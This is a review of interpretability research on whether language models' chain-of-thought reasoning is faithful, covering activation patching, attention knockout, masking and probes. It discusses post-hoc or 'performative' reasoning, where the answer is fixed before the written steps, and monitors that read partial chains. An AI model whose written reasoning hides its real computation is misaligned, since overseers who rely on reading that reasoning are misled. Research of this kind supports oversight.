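In the source run, the model reasoned step by step, and the researchers stored the hidden states at every token of its reasoning. In the target run, the prompt told the model to give only the final number and not to show steps. At one layer, the researchers then replaced the hidden state at the last position of this prompt with the hidden state of one reasoning token from the same layer. The model then wrote up to 400 tokens. The researchers repeated this for every reasoning token at about half the layers.

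Without a patch, LLaMA answered 8.7% of the questions correctly in the target run, compared with 84.6% when it reasoned. For Qwen, the figures were 19.8% and 89.2%. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5% of questions in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen, including most of those the original chain got wrong. LLaMA's chains gave wrong answers to 211 questions, and patching in a state from the chain produced the right answer for all but six of them.

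The headline figures are less impressive than they look, because they count a question as a success if any of its patches succeeds. LLaMA's chains averaged 172 tokens in a later study with the same set-up, which gives nearly 3,000 patches per question. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 95% of questions would have at least one success. Real patches are not independent, but a rate calculated this way will be high even when individual patches rarely succeed.

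The success rate of individual patches is more informative. In LLaMA, it ranged from 18.2% at layer 5 to 32.7% at layer 17, well above the 8.7% accuracy of the unpatched run. When the chain had ended in a wrong answer, an average of only 12.6% of patches worked, with a median of 8.1%. A weaker signal in the chain may not be the only reason, since those questions are probably also harder.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced the inserted states with random vectors of the same length (norm). Only 20.7% of these patches still led to the correct answer, so the content of the state matters. The remaining successes must have come from the model's own processing of the question, which was still in the prompt, because a random vector cannot contain the solution to a word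 problem.

### An answer or a prompt to start reasoning

A patch can help in at least two ways. It may carry a result that the chain had already worked out, or it may cause the model to write out the solution despite the instruction not to. What LLaMA wrote after each patch suggests that the second effect is common:

| Text after the patch | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in several steps | 62.5% |
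| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short reasoning step | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only a final answer, it was right about as often as the unpatched model. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the model wrote new reasoning.

The positions of the successful states also suggest that the patches did not mainly carry finished results. If they did, later states should work better, since more of the calculation is complete by then. But in LLaMA, states from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. States at verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with only 19.2% for states at the results of calculations. This second gap was wider in Qwen (47.4% and 11.9%).

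In one problem, the model must work out how many days 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. LLaMA's original chain left out the number of cats and gave the answer 6. The researchers copied the hidden state at the word "need", thirteen tokens into the chain, into the direct run. The model then worked through the problem again and reached the correct answer, 2. The patch may only have started a second attempt that happened to go better, without containing the answer itself.

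When the model could write a long response, inserting the state from a single early location, with the relative position and layer fixed, led to the right answer on up to 80% of questions, close to LLaMA's normal accuracy with reasoning. We would expect this if the state switched the model from giving short answers to working through problems.

Some later states probably carry results. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter of the chain recovered the most answers. But the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of position and layer to find this advantage, and the useful states were in different places for different questions.

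An experimenter could separate the two effects by inserting states from the reasoning chain for a different question. These states could still prompt the model to reason but would not contain the right intermediate values. The study did not include this control.

### Directions built from successful patches

In a follow-up paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the patching test to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions. They called a chain state "recovering" if inserting it led to the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

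A probe could usually distinguish recovering hidden states from non-recovering ones on questions outside its training data. Given one state of each kind from the same task, it ranked the recovering state higher about 84% of the time for LLaMA and 80% for Qwen.

The researchers then used the labels to build a direction for each question. If c⁺ is the average of its recovering states and c⁻ the average of its failed states, the direction is:

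d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its norm. This replaced its original direction entirely, so it effectively transplants an averaged state. They did this once, near the end of the network, before the model generated anything. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
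| Direct prompt, unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotated to d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average d for the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, the model also wrote less, averaging 19 tokens compared with about 200 to 250 for a normal chain. LLaMA correctly answered 64% of the questions it had missed under both ordinary prompts, and Qwen 70%.

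These results do not mean that the model could have reached 85% on its own, because the correct answers helped choose the directions. To build d, the researchers generated the chain, patched each of its states into the direct prompt and compared every result with the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, for example, some chain states might push the model towards "true" and others towards "false", whatever the reasoning contained. Selecting the states that give the correct answer would then produce a direction that also gives the correct answer.

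The Boolean Expressions task, which has only these two answers, fits this explanation. LLaMA scored 100% with d and 7% with the average of the failed states, compared with 58% on the unchanged direct prompt. With a state that contains no information about the answer, LLaMA should score around 50%, unless the state stops it from giving a readable answer.

The selection problem is smaller in GSM8K, where the answer can be any number and the model often wrote out the calculation after the rotation. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. LLaMA answered 121 with the direct prompt, but after the rotation it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71". Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9% to 86%, about the same as with a normal chain of thought.

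Averaging the directions over a task removed the overall gain, and so did replacing them with directions that a trained model predicted from the direct prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that each direction is specific to its question. This holds for most tasks, but not fully for arithmetic. The average direction raised LLaMA's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from near zero to 48% on a set of multistep sums. Qwen's accuracy rose by 24 and 42 points on the same tasks. An average over hundreds of problems cannot contain the answer to each one, so the gain on arithmetic from the average direction must come from something more general, such as a tendency to write out the calculation.

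### Swapping attention heads, with another question as control

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested hidden states from other questions. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Each prompt began with one worked example, which either showed the steps or gave only the answer. Both versions led the model to introduce its answer with "The answer is".

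The researchers moved the outputs of individual attention heads instead of whole hidden states. They took a head's output at one token of the chain and inserted it into the direct run just after "The answer is", where the model was about to write the number. They tried every chain token and every head.

Patching any single head did not move the output meaningfully closer to the reasoning run's. The researchers then grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group and patched them all together. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the patched run and those of the reasoning run. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and at most 0.693.

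| Patch | Average divergence from the reasoning run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 |
| Heads from the same question's chain | 0.2415 |
| Heads from another question's chain | 0.2594 |

Activations from another question's chain achieved 88% of the reduction that the question's own chain achieved, while random activations did not reproduce it. Most of the reduction therefore did not require information about the specific problem. With only 32 problems, even the remaining difference could be noise.

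Dura and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of partly reusable signals that support reasoning, but those signals may have little to do with solving the problem. Any reasoning run may contain information about the answer's format, or about how a number usually follows "The answer is", and transferring that information would make the output distributions more alike.

The selection procedure may also account for some of the improvement. The researchers chose heads separately for each problem by how much they reduced the divergence, then used the same measure to evaluate the combined patch. They also selected heads for the random control, but from fewer options, with only one random activation per head.

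A second measure was the correct answer's lead over its nearest competitor. Patching from the same question recovered 18% of the difference in this lead between the direct and reasoning runs, a modest effect that applies only to the first token of the answer. The divergence measure does not measure correctness, so on the 11 of 32 problems that the reasoning run got wrong, a lower divergence could mean that the patch moved the model towards a mistake.

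The researchers also tested whether the selected heads were necessary by setting their outputs to zero while the model reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero, compared with a fall to 37.5% when they disabled the same number of random heads. But disabling heads selected with random activations lowered it to 12.5%, so part of the effect may come from choosing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Disabling the heads chosen from real chains also cut accuracy on plain sums without a word problem, from 34.4% to 9.4%. Dura and colleagues therefore describe these heads as supporting several functions, including formatting and generating numbers, and not reasoning alone.

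### Swapping sparse features

Sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues used to remove features from a hidden state, also let researchers swap selected features between runs. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this on GSM8K with two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced selected feature values in a direct run with those from a chain-of-thought run, rebuilt the hidden state and measured the change in the correct answer's log-probability.

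In the larger model, the swap usually raised this log-probability. With one of the autoencoders, swapping just two features raised it by more than 3.2. In the smaller model, the effect was unreliable and often negative. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

However, the experiment swapped hidden states computed before the model had written any reasoning. The CoT prompt contained three worked examples followed by a new question, and the direct prompt contained only the question. The researchers took the states from the question's last token in layer 2. The swap therefore tests how the worked examples affect the way the model processes the question. It cannot show whether a later answer would depend on the model's own steps.

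The features are also hard to compare because Chen and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt. Feature 40 in one need not represent the same thing as feature 40 in the other, so copying a value between them could change its meaning.

Swapping randomly chosen features often had a larger effect than swapping the ones that differed most between the runs. In the paper's main example, the gain was 4.3 for random features and 1.2 for the most different ones. The researchers take this to mean that useful information is spread over many features. But most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so a random selection from the full set should mostly replace zeros with zeros. Such a large gain suggests that something else contributed, possibly rebuilding the hidden state. Swapping in features from an unrelated prompt, or rebuilding the state without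 a swap, would help to check this.

### Useful information and information the model used

Even a perfect transplant would not show whether the original run used the transplanted information. The clearest example is the wrong chains in GSM8K, where whatever information the useful states contained did not determine the original answer.

The same gap exists when the chain ends correctly. Later tokens in the original run may not use a chain state, but the transplant puts that state at the last position of the prompt, where it directly controls the next word and everything that follows. A state taken from the token "need" can therefore restart the reasoning from that position even if no later token in the original chain attended to it.

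Evidence that a model uses its stated reasoning has to come from changing the hidden state inside the original run. Kudo and colleagues did this by replacing one number with another, and the model wrote the new result. Removal tests are closer to this method than transplants are, but a reasoning chain and a direct answer have different lengths, so most positions in the chain have no counterpart in the direct-answer run.

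In the prompt about (23 + 17) × 3, for instance, only the words "Final answer: 120" follow the question when the steps are missing. If the experimenter matched positions by counting from the start, the first positions of the chain would receive states from those words, and the remaining positions would have no match. The patch would then insert a representation of the answer into the chain, even though the experiment is meant to test whether the answer depends on the chain. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues do not explain how they paired the positions.

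Transplants avoid the need for a one-to-one match, but the experimenter must still decide where to put each state. Mehrafarin and colleagues chose the last position of the prompt because patches there changed the output most. Dura and colleagues lined up the two runs at the phrase "The answer is", but this still put an attention head's output from the word "friends" where the model was about to write a number. A failed transplant may therefore mean only that the information was put where the network could not use it, or that the combination of states was unlike those the network normally produces.

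Replacing the chain with filler of the same length would give every position a counterpart, but some models answer better with filler than without it, which would complicate the comparison. A chain for a different question with the same sentence structure would be a closer match. Overwriting the states at "23 + 17 = 40" with those from "31 + 14 = 45" would keep the positions and the type of step the same. If the model used the step, its next result should change from 120 to 135.

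## Measuring and blocking attention to reasoning steps

Researchers can study attention within a single run, whereas swapping hidden states between runs requires a second run whose positions match the first. A reasoning step can reach later tokens only through attention, so researchers can measure how strongly those tokens attend to the step, or block that attention and see what changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did both, treating each sentence of the chain as one step.

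The researchers used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

### From token weights to receiver heads

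At each token t, an attention head gives every token u up to that point a weight α(t, u), and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is

o(t) = Σ α(t, u) v(u), summed over u

where v(u) is a vector that the head computes from the hidden state at u. For a chain of 4,200 tokens, a single head has nearly nine million of these weights. Bogdan and colleagues reduced them to a matrix with one entry per pair of sentences:

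M(j, i) = the average of α(t, u) over all tokens t in sentence j and u in sentence i

If sentence 40 has 10 tokens and sentence 12 has 30, M(40, 12) is the average of 300 weights. Because it is an average, a long sentence doesn't score higher just for having more tokens.

The researchers then averaged each column of the matrix to find how much attention a sentence receives from later ones. They left out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, since most heads attend to nearby text anyway. This gives each head a list of scores, one per sentence, and the kurtosis of the list shows whether the head concentrates on a few sentences:

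kurtosis = the average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Suppose a chain has ten sentences. One head gives nine of them a score of 0.01 and the tenth 0.11. Another head gives five sentences 0.01 and five 0.03. Both heads have a mean score of 0.02, but the first has a kurtosis of 8.1 and the second a kurtosis of 1. Bogdan and colleagues call heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads".

A head's kurtosis is fairly stable across problems. The heads' values on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their values on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to pick out the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. However, the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

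Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work received the most attention from these heads, and sentences that carry out a calculation received little. Position may explain part of this difference. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so sentences late in the chain share attention with more earlier sentences, which tends to reduce the attention they receive. Late sentences are also closer on average to the text that follows them, which tends to increase it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position invalidated their results, but they list it as a confound and correct for it only by leaving out nearby pairs.

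### Removing the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter for accuracy by disabling them while the model attempted 32 MATH problems, 16 times each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in each layer. The model solved 64.1% of the problems with all 1,920 heads working.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
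|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 disabled, the 9.6-point gap between the two kinds was statistically significant (p = 0.02). In some late layers, more than half the heads counted as receiver heads, so the control had to include a few of them, which probably narrowed the gap.

These heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the control produced most of the same damage. Disabling a head also stops everything else it does, including attending to the question, so the experiment does not show that the model needed the particular sentences these heads focus on.

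### Why attention weight is not use

A head's output depends on v(u) as well as α(t, u), so a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. If v(u) is close to zero, or later layers do not use what the head adds, token u has little influence however much attention it receives. Many models give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, which carries almost no information. Researchers call this an attention sink.

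Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found such a sink in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They also found that the final answer attended substantially to the reasoning, and more than to the question. As the model wrote the answer, some heads in the middle layers shifted their attention along the reasoning in step with it. But a few heads in early layers scored highly for attention to the reasoning only because they spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, and the reasoning was the longest section. Strong attention alone does not establish that the answer depends on the reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues went on to patch hidden states.

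Even the shares of attention given to the question and the reasoning depend on how researchers count them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report that the final answer token of a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 71% of its attention to the question and 29% to the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning received more attention than the question in a model of the same size and family. The two studies used different problems, and Basu and Chakraborty measured only the final answer token, on 15 problems. Their two shares add up to 100%, leaving no separate category for the attention sink. If they counted it as part of the question, that could explain much of the difference.

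A token can also have a large effect while receiving almost no attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a model trained on a number-theory problem, with inputs at numbered positions. Patching position 31 had the largest effect on the output, although the attention weight on it was below 0.01 in the head examined. Position 11 was one of the two positions that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effects.

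Attention can be nearly the same whether or not a model acts on what it reads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it failed. When the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it failed. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

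### Real and shuffled chains

Basu and Chakraborty tried to separate attention to the steps' content from attention to their position. They measured a drop in attention with the model's real chain and again after shuffling its sentences, then took the difference. If a model attends to that part of the text regardless of its content, the difference should be close to zero. They used 50 examples per task. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

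| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Commonsense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty interpret a gap of at least 7 points as a sign that the model processes the meaning of its steps. They say this threshold follows a natural break in the results, but the table has gaps of 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, so no break is visible. They also describe DeepSeek-R1, the model trained for reasoning, as having the largest gaps, but that is true only of the sentiment task. Its gap averages 9.8 points over the five tasks, compared with 10.0 for Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 differs more clearly from the smallest model, which averages 2.8.

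Attention to the reasoning steps did not always match the answer's dependence on them. Qwen3-8B seemed to attend to its steps even where removing them left the answer unchanged. The smallest model showed no gap on GSM8K, although removing a step from the text changed its answer 55% of the time.

The control also has a weakness, because shuffling keeps every statement in the text and changes only the order. In a real chain, the sentence that states the result usually comes just before the answer. Shuffling often moves it further away, which could change how much attention it receives even if the model were insensitive to the meaning of the other steps. Shuffling only the earlier sentences and keeping the last one in place would help show whether a change in attention comes from the position of the result or from the model's sensitivity to the other steps.

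### Blocking attention to one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This technique, called attention knockout, comes from 2023 work by Geva and colleagues on how models recall facts (*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, 2025).

A head uses the softmax function to turn raw scores into weights, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. The other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If a token gave a weight of 0.5 to the blocked sentence and 0.3 and 0.2 to two other parts of the text, the new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to the sentence in every layer and head, for all tokens after it. The model then read the rest of its original chain instead of writing a new one.

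At each later token, they compared the model's predictions with and without the block using the KL divergence. With p for the normal probabilities and q for those under the block, two later papers that use the method define it as

D_KL(p || q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)], summed over possible next tokens v

Bogdan and colleagues averaged the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens in the sentence, which gives one number for each pair of sentences.

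Their worked example asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, but the model first arrives at 20. Suppose the next token must be one of these two numbers. With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms, blocking two different sentences might have these effects:

| | Probability of "19" | Probability of "20" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one sentence | falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | rises from 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.37 |
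| Blocking another | rises from 0.60 to 0.95 | falls from 0.40 to 0.05 | 0.56 |

The second block has the higher score even though it makes the correct answer more likely. A high divergence shows that the sentence affected the prediction, but doesn't show in which direction.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, makes the same point with a real example. Dalton gave long addition problems to versions of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of training. After the last stage, which rewarded correct answers, blocking steps that handled a carried digit had a larger effect than blocking randomly chosen parts of the chain. The version from the previous stage was about as sensitive to blocking these steps, but its reasoning did not improve its accuracy as much.

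The random blocks matter because Dalton scores each step by its largest effect on the answer or on any later step. An early step has more later steps to affect, so it has more chances of a high score. The random blocks show how high the scores would be for parts of the chain with no special role.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, used attention suppression to decide which weights to keep when shrinking a model, and tried to correct for sentence position with a formula. Each sentence's score was its average effect over all later tokens, minus the average effect of the sentences before it. The first sentence keeps its full score because no sentences come before it. If three sentences each have an effect of 0.2, the corrected scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the formula can favor the first sentence instead of removing its advantage.

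### Checking suppression against resampling

Suppression relies on the assumptions that next-token predictions capture what a sentence means and that the block does not make the model behave abnormally. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the results with those from resampling, which depends on neither assumption. In resampling, the model rewrites a passage many times. The rank correlation between the two sets of sentence-to-sentence effects averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34.

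The researchers consider these correlations substantial, since resampling is noisy and measures something partly different from what suppression measures. When the model rewrites a step, everything after it can change, so resampling includes effects that pass through later text, while suppression keeps that text fixed. This would explain why the two methods agree better on nearby sentences, which have less text between them.

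Still, a correlation of 0.20 means the two rankings share only about 4% of their variation, and 0.34 means about 12%. Some of the agreement may come from distance, if both kinds of effect fade as sentences get further apart. Distance cannot easily explain the 0.34, because that figure comes from nearby pairs, whose distances vary little. The comparison supports the claim that suppression detects real dependence on average, but it only weakly supports any single link between two sentences.

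Bogdan and colleagues also concede that suppression "effectively requires the model to process out-of-distribution information". A model can normally attend to every earlier sentence, but under the block it has to continue a text in which one sentence is present but unreadable, and later sentences may refer to it. Some of the measured divergence could come from this disruption, and a random block like Dalton's would help estimate how much.

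### The bit length of hexadecimal 66666

Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and a zero at the front of a number doesn't count toward its length, so the correct length is 19.

In sentence 12 of the chain, the model raised the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and resampling showed that this sentence had more influence than any other in the chain. By sentence 32, the model had reached the decimal value, 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288) and so needs 19 binary digits. The model pointed out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the conversion and then tried to explain the discrepancy.

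Suppression gave particularly large effects for these pairs:

| Blocked sentence | Later sentences affected |
|---|---|
| 12: doubt about the 20 digits | 43: the new method gives 19; 66: leading zeros do not count |
| 32: the decimal value | 46: a decision to check the calculation; 59: the value seems correct |
| 43: the new method gives 19 | 65: why do the results differ? |

Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as a "tentative" circuit for self-correction, in which two conflicting results lead the model to look for the cause. It is encouraging that the links fit what a reader would expect from the text, but the researchers chose this chain as an illustration, so it cannot show how often such patterns occur.

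At least one link could be explained by repeated wording. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros. When attention to sentence 12 is blocked, the model may assign that phrase a lower probability in sentence 66, even if its reasoning has not changed. The divergence therefore combines changes in wording with changes in reasoning.

The self-correction was also less direct than in the summary. After giving the right explanation in sentence 66, the model went back to 20 digits in sentence 68, and sentence 71 was a question about which answer was correct. Suppression measured how earlier sentences affected these later ones, but did not directly measure which sentences the final answer needed.

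### Information that takes another route

If only the answer position is blocked from attending to a reasoning step, the step's content can still reach it through other tokens. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, show this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 250 image-question pairs, all with yes-or-no questions, and placed the question before or after the image. They then blocked the final position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the question at every layer.

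When the question came last, the block lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. Blocking a random span of text of the same size lowered it by only 0.8 points. The answer therefore depended on reading the question directly, but the block did not remove all of the question's influence. The prompt ended with a short request to answer yes or no. The tokens of that request, which Abhinandan and colleagues call relay tokens, could still attend to the question, and the final position could still attend to them.

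When the question came first, the same block raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The question could still have influenced the answer through the image tokens, which came after it and could attend to it. Their hidden states changed depending on whether the question was there. Blocking the answer from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the answer was using states that already contained some information about the question.

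The full stop after "86" in the Tesla example could act as a relay in the same way. A small effect from a block that covers only the colon is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the number.

### What a mask can guarantee

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, state precisely what a block of this kind removes. Their aim is to make models more faithful by preventing the answer from bypassing the reasoning, so they block the answer's attention to the question and leave the chain readable. Let z be the question, y the answer and h the hidden states at the chain's tokens. With the mask in place,

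p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

In every layer, the mask sets the attention weights from answer tokens to question tokens to zero, so attention cannot carry information directly from the question to the answer. Feed-forward layers cannot do so either, because they process each position separately. An answer token can therefore receive information about the question only from the reasoning chain's states or from earlier answer tokens, which are under the same restriction.

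The equation holds only once h is fixed, and the model computed h while the chain could still attend to the question, so the chain's states may contain information about the question that its words do not. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the mask removes only the direct path. The proof does not establish the equation with the chain's visible text in place of h, which would be a much stronger result.

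One of their experiments suggests that the difference can matter. On StrategyQA, they masked the whole question, kept the text of the chain fixed and replaced the question with a different one. The answer still changed in 65% of cases. If no information about the question had reached the answer, both answers would have been random draws from the same probabilities, and two such draws between "true" and "false" differ at most half the time on average. Unless many answers were unreadable, the question was probably affecting the answer through the chain's hidden states.

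On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, the same change of question altered only 0.2% of answers, but the answer options stayed visible. How much of the hidden information matters therefore seems to depend on the task. In true-or-false questions, the mask can hide the statement the model must judge, and the chain's text may not repeat it.

The mask also raised scores on tests that edit the text. With Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in 4% of cases without the mask and in 61% with it, before any additional training. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 92.2% and 93.4%, so the chain's states were sufficient for most answers. But the higher score applies to the masked model, which has little information besides the answer options when the question is blocked and the chain is replaced by dots. The unmasked model gave nearly the same answers while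 it could read the question, and the experiment cannot show whether it was using the question or the chain.

### When several routes carry the same value

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, traced these routes in a three-layer transformer. The model passes through six latent positions, which hold vectors instead of written reasoning, between a start marker and an end marker. Its task is to multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 66 − 50 = 16.

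Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six latent positions or either marker. Accuracy fell to 3.8% on problems that the model had answered correctly before. They then reopened one position at a time. In a separate test, they replaced the state at one position with the state from a problem with a different intermediate value, and counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer. The table shows both results for six of the eight positions.

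| Position | Accuracy with only this position open | Answers that followed the swapped state |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent position 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent position 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent position 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent position 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | 0% |

Positions 3 and 4 also each restored most of the accuracy on their own, to 94% and 80%. Any of the first four positions can therefore supply the value needed for the answer. Blocking one of them would probably change little, so an experimenter who blocked them one at a time might wrongly conclude that the model used none of them.

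The direct link from a position to the answer can be a misleading measure of that position's influence. The answer gains almost nothing from attending to the start marker, yet changing the marker's state redirected more answers than changing any other position, because the later positions read the value from the marker and the answer reads it from them. By contrast, position 5 holds enough information to support 47% of the answers when nothing else is available, but the answer hardly responds to it when the other positions are open.

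*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar relay in another model that reasons in vectors. The model needed the earlier vectors to build the last one, but the last one was then enough to produce the answer. When the model answered, about half the attention in the first layer went to the last vector. Blocking attention from the answer to the earlier vectors would make them look unnecessary, because the last vector already contained their contribution.

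The method in *Thought Anchors* closes this kind of route by blocking every later token's access to the sentence, so no later token can pick up the content from the sentence's hidden states and pass it on. However, the later text still includes anything the model wrote because it had read the sentence. In the hexadecimal problem, the model repeated the value 419,430 in sentences 33, 35 and 39. With sentence 32 blocked, later tokens could still read the value there, so the measured effect is likely to understate how much the chain depended on the original calculation. Blocking all the copies too would address this, but it would make more of the text unreadable and take the model further from its normal operation.

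## Tests for an answer fixed by a hint or before the reasoning

Researchers can look for another cause of the answer instead of blocking a reasoning step. The answer may be fixed before the model writes its chain of thought, or it may come from a hint in the prompt that the chain never mentions. In either case, the written steps might only justify the answer. But an early answer or a hint can also influence the written steps, which can in turn influence the final answer, so finding another cause does not show that the model didn't use its steps.

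### Reading the answer before the chain

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early answers in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, an action is socially acceptable, a statement about sport is plausible, or a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the hidden state at the final colon.

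From 500 training questions, they averaged the states that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's hidden state for that question pointed along w. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would give 0.5.

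| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The correct answer and the model's own leaning usually agree, so a probe like this might be picking up the correct answer instead. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right when it reasoned, and the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have mispredicted the model's answer whenever the model was wrong.

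The AUC was lowest on logical deduction, where writing a chain of thought helped most. For example, writing a chain raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on this task from 65.4% to 89.6%. This fits the arithmetic experiments of Kudo and colleagues, whose probes could not find the final answer before the model wrote its chain.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar signals in two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and used them to predict whether the model would call a tool (an external function such as a weather lookup). On both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the AUC was above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. It dropped early in the reasoning and later recovered to nearly 1. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

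### Easy and hard questions

How early an answer becomes readable depends heavily on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from only part of its chain, in three ways:

- An attention probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Ordinary probes on single tokens did little better than guessing.
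- In forced answering, the researchers cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial chain and reported which answer it pointed to, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its hidden states already indicate a confident answer.

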